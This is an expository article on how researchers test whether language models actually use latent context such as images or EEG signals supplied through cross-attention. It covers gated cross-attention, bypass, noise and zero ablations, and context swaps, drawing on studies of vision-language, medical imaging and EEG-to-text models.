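# Testing whether a language model uses latent context injected through cross-attention

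## How non-textual context reaches a language model, and how the model can ignore it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many current models also take input that is not text, such as photographs, video, sensor readings, brain recordings, or the internal states of another model. A second network, the encoder, turns that input into a list of vectors, which the language model receives alongside the text as information for its answer. These vectors are called latent context, or context for short. One common way to supply them is cross-attention, a kind of layer that lets each position in the text draw on the vectors. A model can receive context and answer well without using what the context contains. Researchers have therefore developed tests of use, most of which involve altering the context and checking how the answer is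 affected.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on the training questions of ReXVQA, a large public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays left out. On held-out questions, the model scored higher than every frontier image-reading system in the comparison and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote justifications for its answers, some indistinguishable from the reference justifications. It did this using only the wording of the questions and patterns in how the benchmark was built.

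Now suppose someone connects an X-ray encoder to the same network and trains it on the same questions, this time with the images. The network can still learn the patterns in the wording, so its test score would look like skill at reading X-rays even if it didn't use the images. Reaching an answer without relying on the content of the context is called bypass.

The patterns can be very crude. In a popular dataset of questions about photographs, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the picture, so they mostly asked about things that were in it. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A network that saw only the question reached 48% on the whole dataset, against 60% for the best network that also saw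 the image. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes models of the period that overwhelmingly replied "2" to "how many" questions, whatever the question asked them to count. Those networks combined image and question by methods older than the ones in use today, but the effect has outlived them. Asadi's group ran four frontier models, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. (The four are closed commercial systems, so nobody outside can sort the result by architecture.)

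### The gated cross-attention layer

Each position in the text has a vector, called its hidden state, which every layer of the network updates. Attention moves information between positions using three kinds of vector. A query represents the kind of information a position could use, a key represents the kind of information a source has, and a value contains the information that the layer copies when the query and key match.

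In cross-attention the queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the context. Write $h$ for the hidden states of the text, one row per position, and $z$ for the context vectors. The layer computes $Q = hW_Q$, $K = zW_K$ and $V = zW_V$ with learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and then updates the text:

$$h' = h + \tanh(a)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

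The product $QK^\top$ compares every text position with every context vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so multiplying by $V$ gives each text position a weighted average of the values. The layer scales that average by $\tanh(a)$, where the gate $a$ is a single number learned for each layer, and adds the result to the hidden state. The tanh keeps the scaling factor between −1 and 1. Working implementations split the computation across several parallel heads and follow it with a gated feed-forward step.

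The design goes back to *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), in which a DeepMind team built a family of vision-language models around existing language models. The largest version starts from a 70-billion-parameter model and adds a cross-attention layer before every seventh block, for about 10 billion new parameters in all. The model receives each image as 64 vectors. The original language model is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change during training. When the team trained those weights too in a smaller version, performance fell by 8%, which they attributed to the model forgetting its earlier training.

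Every gate in Flamingo starts at zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the update reduces to $h' = h$, and the new model initially gives the same output as the text-only model inside it. Otherwise, the untrained layers would add random vectors to a working network. Removing the zero start from the 3-billion-parameter version made training unstable and lowered its overall score from 70.7 to 66.5. At $a = 0$, the gradients for $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are also zero, because they contain a factor of $\tanh(0)$. In the attention step, only the gate gets a training signal at first, so the layer can't begin to learn what to attend to until the gate moves away from zero.

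MOSS-VL, an open model for live video described in OpenMOSS's *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), still uses this design. Its language decoder has 48 layers, of which 12 are gated cross-attention and the other 36 process only text. The language model stays frozen only during the first training stage, after which all the weights train together. Closing the gates after training therefore doesn't restore the original language model, as it does with Flamingo, because the text layers have adapted to having the context. The image vectors never enter the text sequence, but each video frame adds a timestamp and a placeholder token to it, so a model could learn how many frames there were and when they came without using the image vectors.

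### Inline injection

The main alternative is to put the context into the input sequence. A small projection maps each context vector to the size of a word embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input). The projected vectors are placed beside the words, usually before the question, and the model processes them with ordinary self-attention. An, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this early fusion in *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion*, a survey of 125 models. Of the 21 models in their comparison table, 15 use it, and Flamingo is among the exceptions. Some systems combine early fusion with cross-attention. In *Towards Visually Grounded Multimodal Summarization via Cross-Modal Transformer and Gated Attention*, Ali, Mollá-Aliod and Naseem (2026) added gated cross-attention to a model that already had the context in its input sequence. They argued that vectors at the front of a sequence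 lose influence in the deeper layers because attention favours recent tokens.

Much of the recent evidence on whether models use their context comes from inline models, which differ from cross-attention models in ways that matter here. Inline context passes through every layer, and each layer rewrites it and may spread its content to the words that follow. Cross-attention context enters only at the added layers, so setting all their gates to zero blocks it completely. Deleting inline vectors shortens the sequence and can shift the position of every word, while deleting cross-attention vectors leaves the text unchanged. Inline context also shares a single softmax with the words, so its share of attention can shrink to almost nothing, whereas a pure cross-attention layer attends only to the context. A measurement on an inline model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about cross-attention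 models. An argument that rests only on the training loss transfers more readily, because both kinds of model usually train on the same loss.

### Why next-token training permits bypass

That loss is the negative log-probability of the correct text, $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, z)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is the context and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. It is low when the model gives the correct tokens high probability, regardless of how the model arrived at those probabilities.

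Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, worked out what a model forfeits by never looking at the image. Let $Q$ now stand for the question, $V$ for the image and $A$ for the answer. The best possible model reaches a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both question and image. The best model that ignores the image reaches $H(A \mid Q)$. The gap between them is

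$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the conditional mutual information, or how much the image tells about the answer to someone who already knows the question. Take a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" 87% of the time, and suppose the image settles it completely. Looking then saves about 0.39 nats of loss per answer (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information). For an evenly balanced question it would save 0.69. So the pressure to look depends on the data, and it can vary enormously. Across ten domains, from chest radiographs to scanned documents, Ahmed's group found that access to the image raised accuracy by anything from 1 to 77 percentage points.

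Long answers further weaken the training pressure to use the context. During training the model sees the correct earlier words while it predicts the next one, so after "the left lung shows a pleural" it can predict "effusion" with little help from the X-ray. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) make the same point in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* about worked solutions to problems, where many of the later tokens follow from the first steps once those steps establish a method.

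Whenever the mutual information is above zero, a model that reads the image has a lower loss than one that doesn't, so a perfect optimiser would end up reading it. The loss alone therefore cannot explain why a real model would settle for bypass, and the model's starting point must be part of the explanation. Ahmed's group suggest that a pretrained language model begins so close to the best text-only solution that little gradient is left for the visual path. Altabaa and Lafferty attached a learned latent code, inline, to a pretrained model and trained the pair to reproduce the model's own responses. The model could ignore the code from the first step, and doing so was already optimal for that objective. Unlike their code, an X-ray carries information from outside the model, so ignoring it raises the loss. But a model with gated cross-attention also starts training in bypass, because every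 gate is at zero and the image has no effect on its output.

A model that starts ignoring latent context may also keep ignoring it. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026), which studies inline latent vectors that a model generates for its own visual reasoning, argues that this collapse is stable. Once the output stops varying with the latent vectors, the gradient through them becomes weak or uninformative, so training loses the signal that could have restored their use.

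Researchers met this failure in text autoencoders a decade earlier. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder to compress a sentence into a latent code and a decoder to rebuild the sentence from the code, word by word. Their loss included a penalty, the KL term, for codes that strayed from a fixed prior distribution. In nearly every run, the encoder ended up producing the prior for every sentence, the penalty fell to zero, and the decoder acted as an ordinary language model. This is called posterior collapse. In its extreme form, as *λ-VAE* (2026) defines it, the mutual information between the data and the code goes to zero. The decoder's strength was a large part of the cause. With countermeasures in place, the best standard model had a KL term of only 2, but the term rose to 15 when Bowman's team hid all the preceding words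 from the decoder. Cross-attention models differ from these autoencoders in that their training normally doesn't penalize them for using information from their context.

### Why accuracy, probes and attention weights do not settle it

A Flamingo model just before its first training step is a useful test case because the context is certain to have no effect on its output. Any sign of context use that could appear in that model therefore doesn't prove that a model uses its context.

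A model that ignores the context can still score high on any benchmark whose questions give their answers away. Training the new layers can also improve accuracy or loss without the model using the context. The layers compute their queries from the text, so their output varies with the text, and they can adapt to the style and vocabulary of the training answers even if the context never changes. Basavaraj and Verma (2026) report in *Zero-Gated Cross-Attention* that their added layers cut the held-out loss of a frozen 40-billion-parameter model from 4.35 to 2.22. They added about 40 billion trainable parameters, made no comparison with mismatched context, and no longer have the raw log of the run. The drop in loss shows that the layers helped, but not whether the content of the context did.

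A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the output alone as insufficient to tell whether it does. The model's own descriptions are also weak evidence. When Asadi's group asked frontier models about images without attaching them, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the presence of a tumour, from a network's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property. Flamingo's image encoder is trained on images and captions before it is connected to the language model, so a probe on its vectors could succeed while the gates are still closed. Probing the text's hidden states after injection is a better test of whether the model uses the information, but the later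 layers may not use what the probe detects. Altabaa and Lafferty could decode the solution strategy from their base model's hidden states before they had trained any latent code, and the model still didn't use the code after standard training.

Attention weights look like the most direct evidence, and in a pure cross-attention layer they are close to worthless as a measure of whether the context matters. The softmax forces each text position's weights over the context to add up to one. They do so for a question about the picture, for a sum in arithmetic, and for a layer whose gate is shut. If all the value vectors are the same, the weighted average is the same whatever the weights are, and the layer adds a constant. A heat map that peaks over the left lung is compatible with an output that never changes from one X-ray to the next. (In an inline model the total weight on the context can at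 least fall, and a total near zero in every layer counts against direct reading. A high total proves no more than it does in cross-attention.)

The size of the gate is slightly better evidence, since a gate at exactly zero rules out use. Alayrac's team saw the gates of their smallest model grow quickly from zero at every depth and took this as a sign that all the layers used the images. They also warned against reading much into differences between layers, because the vectors that the gates multiply may differ in scale. Basavaraj and Verma report an average gate of 0.07, but the gated output could be large or small depending on the scale of the vector.

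### Interventions

All of these signs come from observing a model's normal runs. An intervention changes one thing in the run and holds the rest fixed. In the standard notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, $do(z = z')$ means setting the context to $z'$, whatever it would otherwise have been. Then $p(y \mid x, do(z = z'))$ is the probability of the answer $y$ when the model gets the text $x$ and the context $z'$. Comparing two ordinary examples does not isolate the effect of the context, because when the X-rays differ, the questions usually differ too. With a neural network, the experimenter can isolate it by keeping every word of the text and exchanging only the context vectors.

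Context is necessary for an answer if the model stops giving that answer when an intervention takes the context away, for example by deleting it or replacing it with noise. Context is sufficient if supplying it makes the model give that answer when it otherwise would not have. Neither condition implies the other. For example, if the question already mentions the patient's enlarged heart, an X-ray that shows the same thing may be sufficient for the diagnosis but not necessary.

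Content dependence asks for something more specific: the answer changes with what the context says, and not merely with its presence, length or position. A model can fail badly without context simply because its later layers expect some vector to arrive, and any vector might do. Ahmed's group give a formal counterpart, which they call grounding:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, V)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q, V')\big)\big]$$

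Here $V'$ is a second image, independently drawn from the images that could accompany the same question, and KL measures how far apart the two answer distributions are. $G$ is zero exactly when the answer distribution does not change with the image. Because $G$ is an average, it can be positive even if the model ignores the image on most questions. It also counts any change in the answer, including one that depends on the X-ray's brightness and not on the disease.

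## Removing the context or replacing it with noise

An experimenter can test whether a model depends on its context by removing the context and checking whether the answers get worse. But the model was trained with context vectors as input, so the experimenter has to choose what to supply instead. Every choice destroys some properties of the real context and keeps others, and the loss of any one of them could explain a drop in accuracy.

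### What each replacement removes and keeps

Giving the model no context removes more than the other controls do, because it eliminates the content, the number of vectors, their scale, and any sign that an input arrived. In an inline model, it also shortens the sequence. Some models refuse to answer without context, and their score then reflects how they handle a missing input.

Replacing the context with zero vectors keeps the number and positions of the vectors but removes their content and scale. Gaussian noise (independent random numbers from a bell curve) gives vectors that differ from one another, as real ones do, but the experimenter picks its scale, which may be far from the scale the model was trained on. Matched noise corrects this by using the same mean and standard deviation as the real vectors, but still lacks the patterns that carry the content. Those statistics should come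 from the whole dataset, because an average over one X-ray's vectors contains information about that X-ray.

Another option is to copy the first context vector into every position. All the keys in a cross-attention layer are then equal, so every context vector gets the same weight and the layer adds the same value to every text position, whatever the query. This prevents selective attention to the context but keeps one real vector. Encoders often mix information about the whole image into each vector, so a model that does well with the repeated vector may still depend on the context's content.

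An oracle run supplies the correct context vectors instead of noise. It is useful when the context normally comes from a weak encoder or from the model's own predictions. If accuracy rises, the model can use good context, and the original vectors were limiting its accuracy. If accuracy doesn't change, the model may be ignoring the vectors, or the original ones may already have been good enough. Only a noise run can tell these two explanations apart.

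### What zeroing does in each kind of model

If the cross-attention layer from the previous section has no bias terms, setting $z = 0$ makes $K = zW_K$ and $V = zW_V$ zero too. Every score in $QK^\top$ is then zero, so the softmax gives each context vector the same weight, and the weighted average of the zero values is zero. The attention step reduces to $h' = h$, as it does with a closed gate.

Zeroing the context vectors is not the same as deleting the new layers, for two reasons. If the attention layer has a bias $b_V$ on its values, every value equals $b_V$, and the layer adds the constant $\tanh(a)\,b_V$ to each text position. The feed-forward step that follows the attention also keeps running on the text. Using a black image is a different intervention from zeroing the vectors, because the encoder turns the image into ordinary non-zero vectors.

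An inline zero vector behaves differently. Its score is also zero, but the softmax exponentiates scores, and $e^0 = 1$. With $n$ zero vectors and words whose scores are $s_j$, the share of attention left for the words is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{n + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With 64 zero vectors and 20 words that each have a score of 1, the words receive 46% of the attention weight. The zero vectors add nothing to the output themselves, but they reduce the words' contribution by more than half.

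Inline vectors set to zero also don't stay zero. Each one has its own query, and a zero query matches everything equally, so the first layer fills the position with an average of the values at earlier positions, which later layers can use. Replacing inline vectors therefore removes their original content, but the model can still compute something at those positions from the earlier text and any earlier image. In pure cross-attention, the context vectors never attend to the text, so the noise stays the same at every layer.

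### The Token Replacement Test

Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026), in *Ablate-to-Validate*, turned these replacements into a standard procedure called the Token Replacement Test. They built it for vision-language models that generate latent vectors as an intermediate step, a kind of visual scratch work, and then read them inline before answering. It runs as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its latent vectors.
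2. Put the same vectors back through the replacement code. This is the identity check. If the result differs from the normal run, the code has disturbed something besides the content, and no later result can be trusted.
3. Replace the vectors with zeros, noise, matched noise and the first vector repeated, holding the prompt, the image, the number of vectors and the decoding procedure fixed. Where a model decides for itself how many vectors to generate, use the number from its normal run on that example.
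4. Where correct vectors exist, insert them as oracle context.

In a controlled trial, the researchers trained two models, LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to decide which of three to five marked points in a photograph is closest to the camera. Before answering, the models produced a depth map, either as continuous vectors or as 100 discrete tokens from a fixed codebook. The table gives accuracy in percent on 372 questions. The last column gives accuracy when the depth map is replaced with copies of its first vector, for the continuous models, or with a constant token, for the discrete ones.

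| Model | Trained without depth tokens | Own depth tokens | Oracle | Random | Repeated or constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, continuous | 76.68 | 74.46 | 74.73 | 72.58 | 74.46 |
| Qwen, continuous | 58.87 | 68.55 | 67.74 | 67.20 | 68.01 |
| LLaVA, discrete | 76.68 | 77.69 | 78.76 | 68.82 | 73.66 |
| Qwen, discrete | 58.87 | 71.24 | 80.64 | 51.34 | 58.87 |

The continuous Qwen model is the most informative case. It beat the version trained without depth tokens by 9.7 points, and it still led by 8.3 points when random vectors replaced its own. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the content of the vectors, such as the extra positions or the training itself. The continuous LLaVA model is less informative because it did worse than the version without depth tokens, so there was no gain to explain. The small differences in these two rows are weak evidence. Each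 question counts for 0.27 points, and LLaVA's oracle improvement is only one question. When the team reran the Qwen test to rule out a caching artefact, the oracle and random scores each rose by three questions.

The results for discrete models show that the test can detect use. On the same task and with the same image in view, random tokens lowered Qwen's score by 19.9 points and oracle tokens raised it by 9.4. This makes the null result for continuous vectors more believable. The damage from a replacement can also exceed what the context was contributing. Discrete tokens had added only 12.4 points over the version trained without them, so the model did worse with random tokens than that version did, because random depth tokens gave it false information about depth.

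The image stayed in place throughout, so the models could estimate depth without the vectors, and the replaced positions could refill from it in the way described above. (The appendix also lists a weight of zero on the depth loss for the reported LLaVA runs, which leaves it unclear what that model's own vectors contained. The oracle result doesn't depend on them.)

The team then applied the test to the existing systems Mirage, Mull-Tokens and CoVT. This Mirage is a model, unrelated to the paper of the same name by Asadi's group.

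| Replacement | Mirage, spatial planning | Mull-Tokens, BLINK | CoVT, CV-Bench 2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (own vectors) | 76.25 | 63.71 | 76.26 |
| First vector repeated | 75.75 | 63.71 | 76.26 |
| Random | 74.75 | 63.86 | 21.39 |
| Matched noise | 76.25 | 63.29 | 74.65 |
| Zeros | 51.50 | 63.43 | 58.97 |

Noise at the wrong scale can make a model seem to depend on its latent vectors more than it does. Replacing CoVT's intermediate visual vectors with ordinary noise cuts accuracy from 76% to 21%, but noise matched to their scale leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Zeros are similarly misleading for Mirage, which loses 25 points with zeros and nothing with matched noise. Oracle vectors didn't help Mirage. For Mull-Tokens, no replacement changed the score by more than three questions out of 700.

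The exact ties in the second row probably mean less than they seem to. In Mull-Tokens and CoVT, the replacement acts on the embeddings of placeholder tokens. The Mull-Tokens prompt contains 20 copies of the same placeholder, so replacing them all with the first changes nothing. The replacement also doesn't remove what the model later computes at those positions.

Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna also tested Mirage on the depth questions. Replacing its latent vectors with zeros cut accuracy from 26% to 8%, which they interpreted as high sensitivity to those vectors. But guessing among three, four or five points also gives 26% on average, so Mirage was doing no better than chance before the change. The drop to well below chance more likely means that it began giving unusable answers, which the scoring counts as wrong.

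All of these models are inline. The procedure is easy to adapt to cross-attention by replacing $z$ before the added layers compute their keys and values, starting with the identity check. However, their numerical results don't transfer, because replaced vectors can't refill in cross-attention.

### Noise in place of brain signals

Research on turning brain recordings into text offers evidence closer to the cross-attention case. EEG-to-text models try to reconstruct the sentence a person was reading from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity made through electrodes on the scalp. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested an influential design of this kind with three pretrained encoder-decoder models, BART, Pegasus and T5. In these models, the decoder, which writes the text, can reach the signal only through cross-attention. Unlike Flamingo's,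 these cross-attention layers are part of the pretrained model and have no gates.

The team trained each model once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested both versions on both kinds of input. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which measures how many of the output's words also occur in the correct sentence. BART scored 13.7 when trained and tested on EEG, 13.9 when trained on EEG and tested on noise, and 14.2 when trained and tested on noise. The EEG-trained version wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" when given the brain signals of someone reading a lukewarm film review.

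Earlier work missed this partly because it scored the models under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding words at every step and only has to predict the next one. This raised BLEU-1 to between 2.6 and 4.5 times its value in free generation. Under teacher forcing, BART scored 39.3 on both EEG and noise, so a model could get a seemingly respectable score without any signal.

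T5 is a possible exception. When trained on EEG, it scored 16.6 when tested on EEG and 15.4 when tested on noise, and a second mix of datasets gave a similar gap. But the version trained on noise came within about a point of the one trained on EEG, and without error bars, a difference that small could be chance.

If a model trained on real signals does just as well when noise replaces them at test time, it isn't relying on them. Another test trains a separate model on noise from the start. If that model does just as well as the one trained on signals, this architecture gained nothing from the signals. This test requires a full training run, but unfamiliarity with noise can't explain a poor result, because the model has seen only noise. The versions trained without depth tokens served a similar purpose in the Token Replacement Test.

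Several groups have since adopted noise or missing input as a standard check. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEMKEY, the clearest cross-attention case among these studies. It sends EEG vectors into a frozen language model as the keys and values of cross-attention layers. Replacing the EEG input with noise made SEMKEY produce gibberish, and its recall of the reference text's content words fell from 2.71% to 0.04%. GLIM, an earlier system built around the encoder-decoder Flan-T5, still wrote fluent sentences from noise, and its recall fell from 1.24% to 0.56%. The older BART-based model gave the same output for every input, and its recall was 2.04% with EEG or noise.

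The collapse shows that SEMKEY needs input that looks like EEG, but it doesn't prove the strict dependence on the signal that Wang and colleagues claim. A model could pass the same test by writing gibberish for anything unusual and a generic sentence for any normal recording. SEMKEY's recall on real signals is also barely higher than that of the model that writes the same sentence every time.

SEMKEY's retrieval scores are better evidence. Its output was closer to the right sentence than to any of three random alternatives 50% of the time (chance is 25%), and closer than to any of 23 alternatives 16% of the time (chance is 4%). The sentences come from film reviews and Wikipedia. If the two were equally common, a system that knew only the source would score about 47% and 8%, so the output seems to reflect something more specific than the source. However, some of this information reaches the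 model through the prompt, because SEMKEY also predicts the sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG and writes them there. Noise in the EEG therefore corrupts the prompt as well. A variant without the cross-attention route scored 40% and 9%, which suggests that both routes contribute.

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared EEG with noise in eight models, using the noise in both training and testing. Some of the models were BART, Pegasus and T5 systems, which use cross-attention. Others, such as EEGNet, were designed to extract features from EEG. On ZuCo, the dataset that Jo's group also used, they found no statistically distinguishable difference between EEG and noise. They attribute this to the data, because brain signals drift from day to day and ZuCo doesn't record the same person reading the same sentence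 repeatedly. On their own dataset, which does repeat sentences, correlations with text embeddings were 9% to 17% for EEG and 1% to 7% for noise.

This measure compares an EEG vector with a text vector, so even a clear success would show that the signal contains linguistic information but not that a language model uses it. The noise scores printed for the new dataset also match those for ZuCo to two decimals in all eight cases. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this match, so the new dataset may not have had its own noise control.

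A third kind of check removes the signal and gives a language model everything else. *EEGHyena2* (2026) compares Llama-2 with an EEG decoder that picks words from a lexicon instead of injecting vectors into a language model. Llama-2 received the same opening words and length limit as the decoder, but no EEG. Llama-2 scored higher on BLEU-2 to BLEU-4 and on a measure of similarity in meaning, while the decoder scored about 1.5 points higher on two measures of word overlap. Both recovered less than 3% of the content words after the opening words.

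### Questions without their images

When the context removed is an image, the drop in score depends heavily on the benchmark. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, ran seven inline vision-language models on 20 benchmarks with and without the image. The table gives some scores for LLaVA-OneVision-8B, the strongest of the seven. The last column gives image reliance, which Palacios and colleagues define as the drop divided by the score with the image.

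| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Image reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO (choosing the right caption) | 90.0 | 80.3 | 0.11 |
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 55.6 | 45.1 | 0.19 |
| ScienceQA | 98.8 | 73.3 | 0.26 |
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 82.0 | 40.4 | 0.51 |
| ChartQA | 86.3 | 13.8 | 0.84 |
| CountBench (counting objects) | 85.3 | 9.4 | 0.89 |
| NaturalBench (designed to defeat blind guessing) | 29.2 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

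Goyal's group rebalanced VQAv2 to remove the shortcuts described earlier, but a model given only the text still answers 40% of it correctly. On ARO, a text-only model scores 80%. Text-only scores like these should accompany any claim of visual skill, though they reflect the benchmark more than the model.

Image reliance also has no correction for guessing, so a benchmark with few answer options will tend to seem less dependent on the image than it is. A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the image or guessing. Another of the models, Cambrian-8B, did better on CV-Bench without the image (33.7) than with it (8.5), because it had been formatting its answers wrongly. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, the only model in the study with cross-attention layers inside the language model, has no image-free scores.

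*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what can go wrong with removing the context. This audit tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five were vision-language models from families that inject images inline, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a simple classifier that used image features and no language model.

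A text-only medical model, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly and beat two of the five models that had the X-rays. On a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, more than any multimodal system that used the image, because it answered "yes" to nearly all of them. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. For the 1,976 questions that can't be answered from the text alone, Lotfinia and colleagues averaged the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. On this measure, the text-only model got 53.0%, and the best vision-language model, Gemma-4-26B, got 63.4%.

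The team also removed each X-ray, or replaced it with Gaussian noise or a photograph of a cat. When shown noise or the cat, the three vision-language models that do use X-rays answered "no" to every question about a finding that they didn't decline. Gemma often declined, stating that there was no chest. A model that always answers "no" has an accuracy equal to the share of questions whose correct answer is "no". That share is 40% across all 1,852 questions about findings, and zero in the block where every finding was present. An experimenter could therefore make the same model look wholly dependent on its images, or hardly dependent at all, by changing the mix of questions.

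The result also depends on how the image is removed. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers and answered "yes" to 30% of the questions. With noise, it never answered "yes", so it could keep only the correct answers that had been "no". The share of correct answers kept in each test depends on how the model answers without a real X-ray, so it doesn't measure how much the model uses one.

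Written reports have the same problem. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) introduces a model called CheXLoc and measures its visual dependence as the fall in report quality when a blank image replaces the X-ray. Quality fell by 0.434 for CheXLoc and by 0.019 to 0.235 for the other models, which include inline systems such as MAIRA-2. But with a blank image, CheXLoc and several of the other models wrote a report with no abnormal findings. Such a report is nearly right for a healthy patient, so the measured dependence would be smaller on a test set with more healthy patients.

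Removing only part of the image avoids much of this, since the model still receives an X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. Of the three vision-language models that use the image, Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 30% and 34% of their correct answers. A black rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed only 3% and 6%, so most of the effect came from what the first rectangle covered. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 18% with the marked region covered and 10% with the corner covered, so more than half of its effect may have come simply from adding a black rectangle. Some evidence usually remains outside the marked region, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the image.

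For the main test, the team gave each model another patient's X-ray instead of removing the image. When the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding in question, the same three models changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the label was the same. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever it was shown. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% of its correct answers when the label was opposite and 14% when it was the same, so the image affected its answers but the finding apparently did not.

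## Swapping in the context of another example

In a swap, the experimenter keeps the text and replaces its context with the real context of a second example, called the donor. For instance, the model might get a question about one patient with another patient's X-ray. Donor context has the usual scale and, unlike noise, the patterns that the encoder normally produces, so the model receives vectors like those it was trained on.

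The simplest version shuffles the contexts across a test set so that no example keeps its own. The model then receives exactly the same collection of contexts as before, and only the pairing of context with text has changed. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi(i)$ be the donor for example $i$. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, define the pairing effect as

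$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(z = z_i)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(z = z_{\pi(i)})]$$

One study tested systems in which one language model passes another its cache, the keys and values it computed while reading. The receiver's self-attention reads the cache alongside its own text, as with inline injection, but the passed vectors stay fixed, as they do in cross-attention. On a set of medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 points. With noise matched to the cache's mean and spread, the receiver got none of 2,500 answers right. With another question's cache, it lost only 0.4 points, and the 90% confidence interval included zero. The receiver therefore needed a well-formed cache, but another question's cache worked about as well as the right one. The zero and noise tests alone would have wrongly suggested that the receiver relied heavily on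 what the sender had worked out.

A swap can also split the total effect of a context into the effect of having any context and the effect of having the right one. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) compared a receiver with no message, with the right message, and with a message from another example. On 60 competition mathematics problems, messages raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem. On grade-school problems, another example's message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2, so the total effect was only −1 point. These messages were also caches, so the figures don't apply to cross-attention, but the same three runs would separate the two effects there.

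### An early version in machine translation

This test predates current language models. Elliott (2018) used it in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation* on three systems that translated English photo captions into German with the photo as extra input. Each system translated 1,014 captions with the right photo (congruent) and with a randomly chosen wrong one (incongruent), and Elliott repeated the shuffle five times. The translations were scored with Meteor, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

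| How the system used the photo | Right photo | Wrong photo |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over regions of the photo | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| Averaged photo features set the decoder's starting state | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Averaged photo features rescaled the word embeddings | 57.3 | 57.3 |

The first two differences were statistically significant. Elliott also measured the probability each system gave the correct translation, and by that measure the first and third systems were sensitive to the swap but the second was not. Only the system with attention over the photo passed both tests. This may be why the paper counts two of the three systems as sensitive, while the abstract in the conference's online record counts one. That system was also the worst translator of the three, even with the right photo, so using the context more didn't make it better at the task. There was little to gain from the photos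 anyway, since the people who wrote the German translations hadn't seen them, and only 13% of the test translations needed correcting once someone took the photo into account.

The attention system was a precursor to cross-attention injection, but it used a recurrent network trained for translation rather than a pretrained language model with added layers.

### Choosing the donor

A swap keeps each context realistic but can make the combination of text and context very strange. If the question is about the colour of a car and the donor's photo shows a kitchen, the model may fail because the two don't fit together. The choice of donor determines whether the experimenter can rule this out.

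The first donor to try is the example itself, as in the identity check of the Token Replacement Test.

A donor with the same answer changes the details of the context but not the answer it supports, so any loss of accuracy measures how much an unfamiliar context disturbs the model. A donor with a different answer also changes which answer the context supports. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions therefore estimates the effect of the content that bears on the answer. Lotfinia's group made this comparison by swapping in X-rays with the same or the opposite label.

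A random shuffle mixes donors that have the same answer as the recipient question with donors that have a different one. On yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, half of the donors have the same answer. A model that followed its context perfectly would therefore still score 50% after the shuffle, which could be mistaken for partial use of the context.

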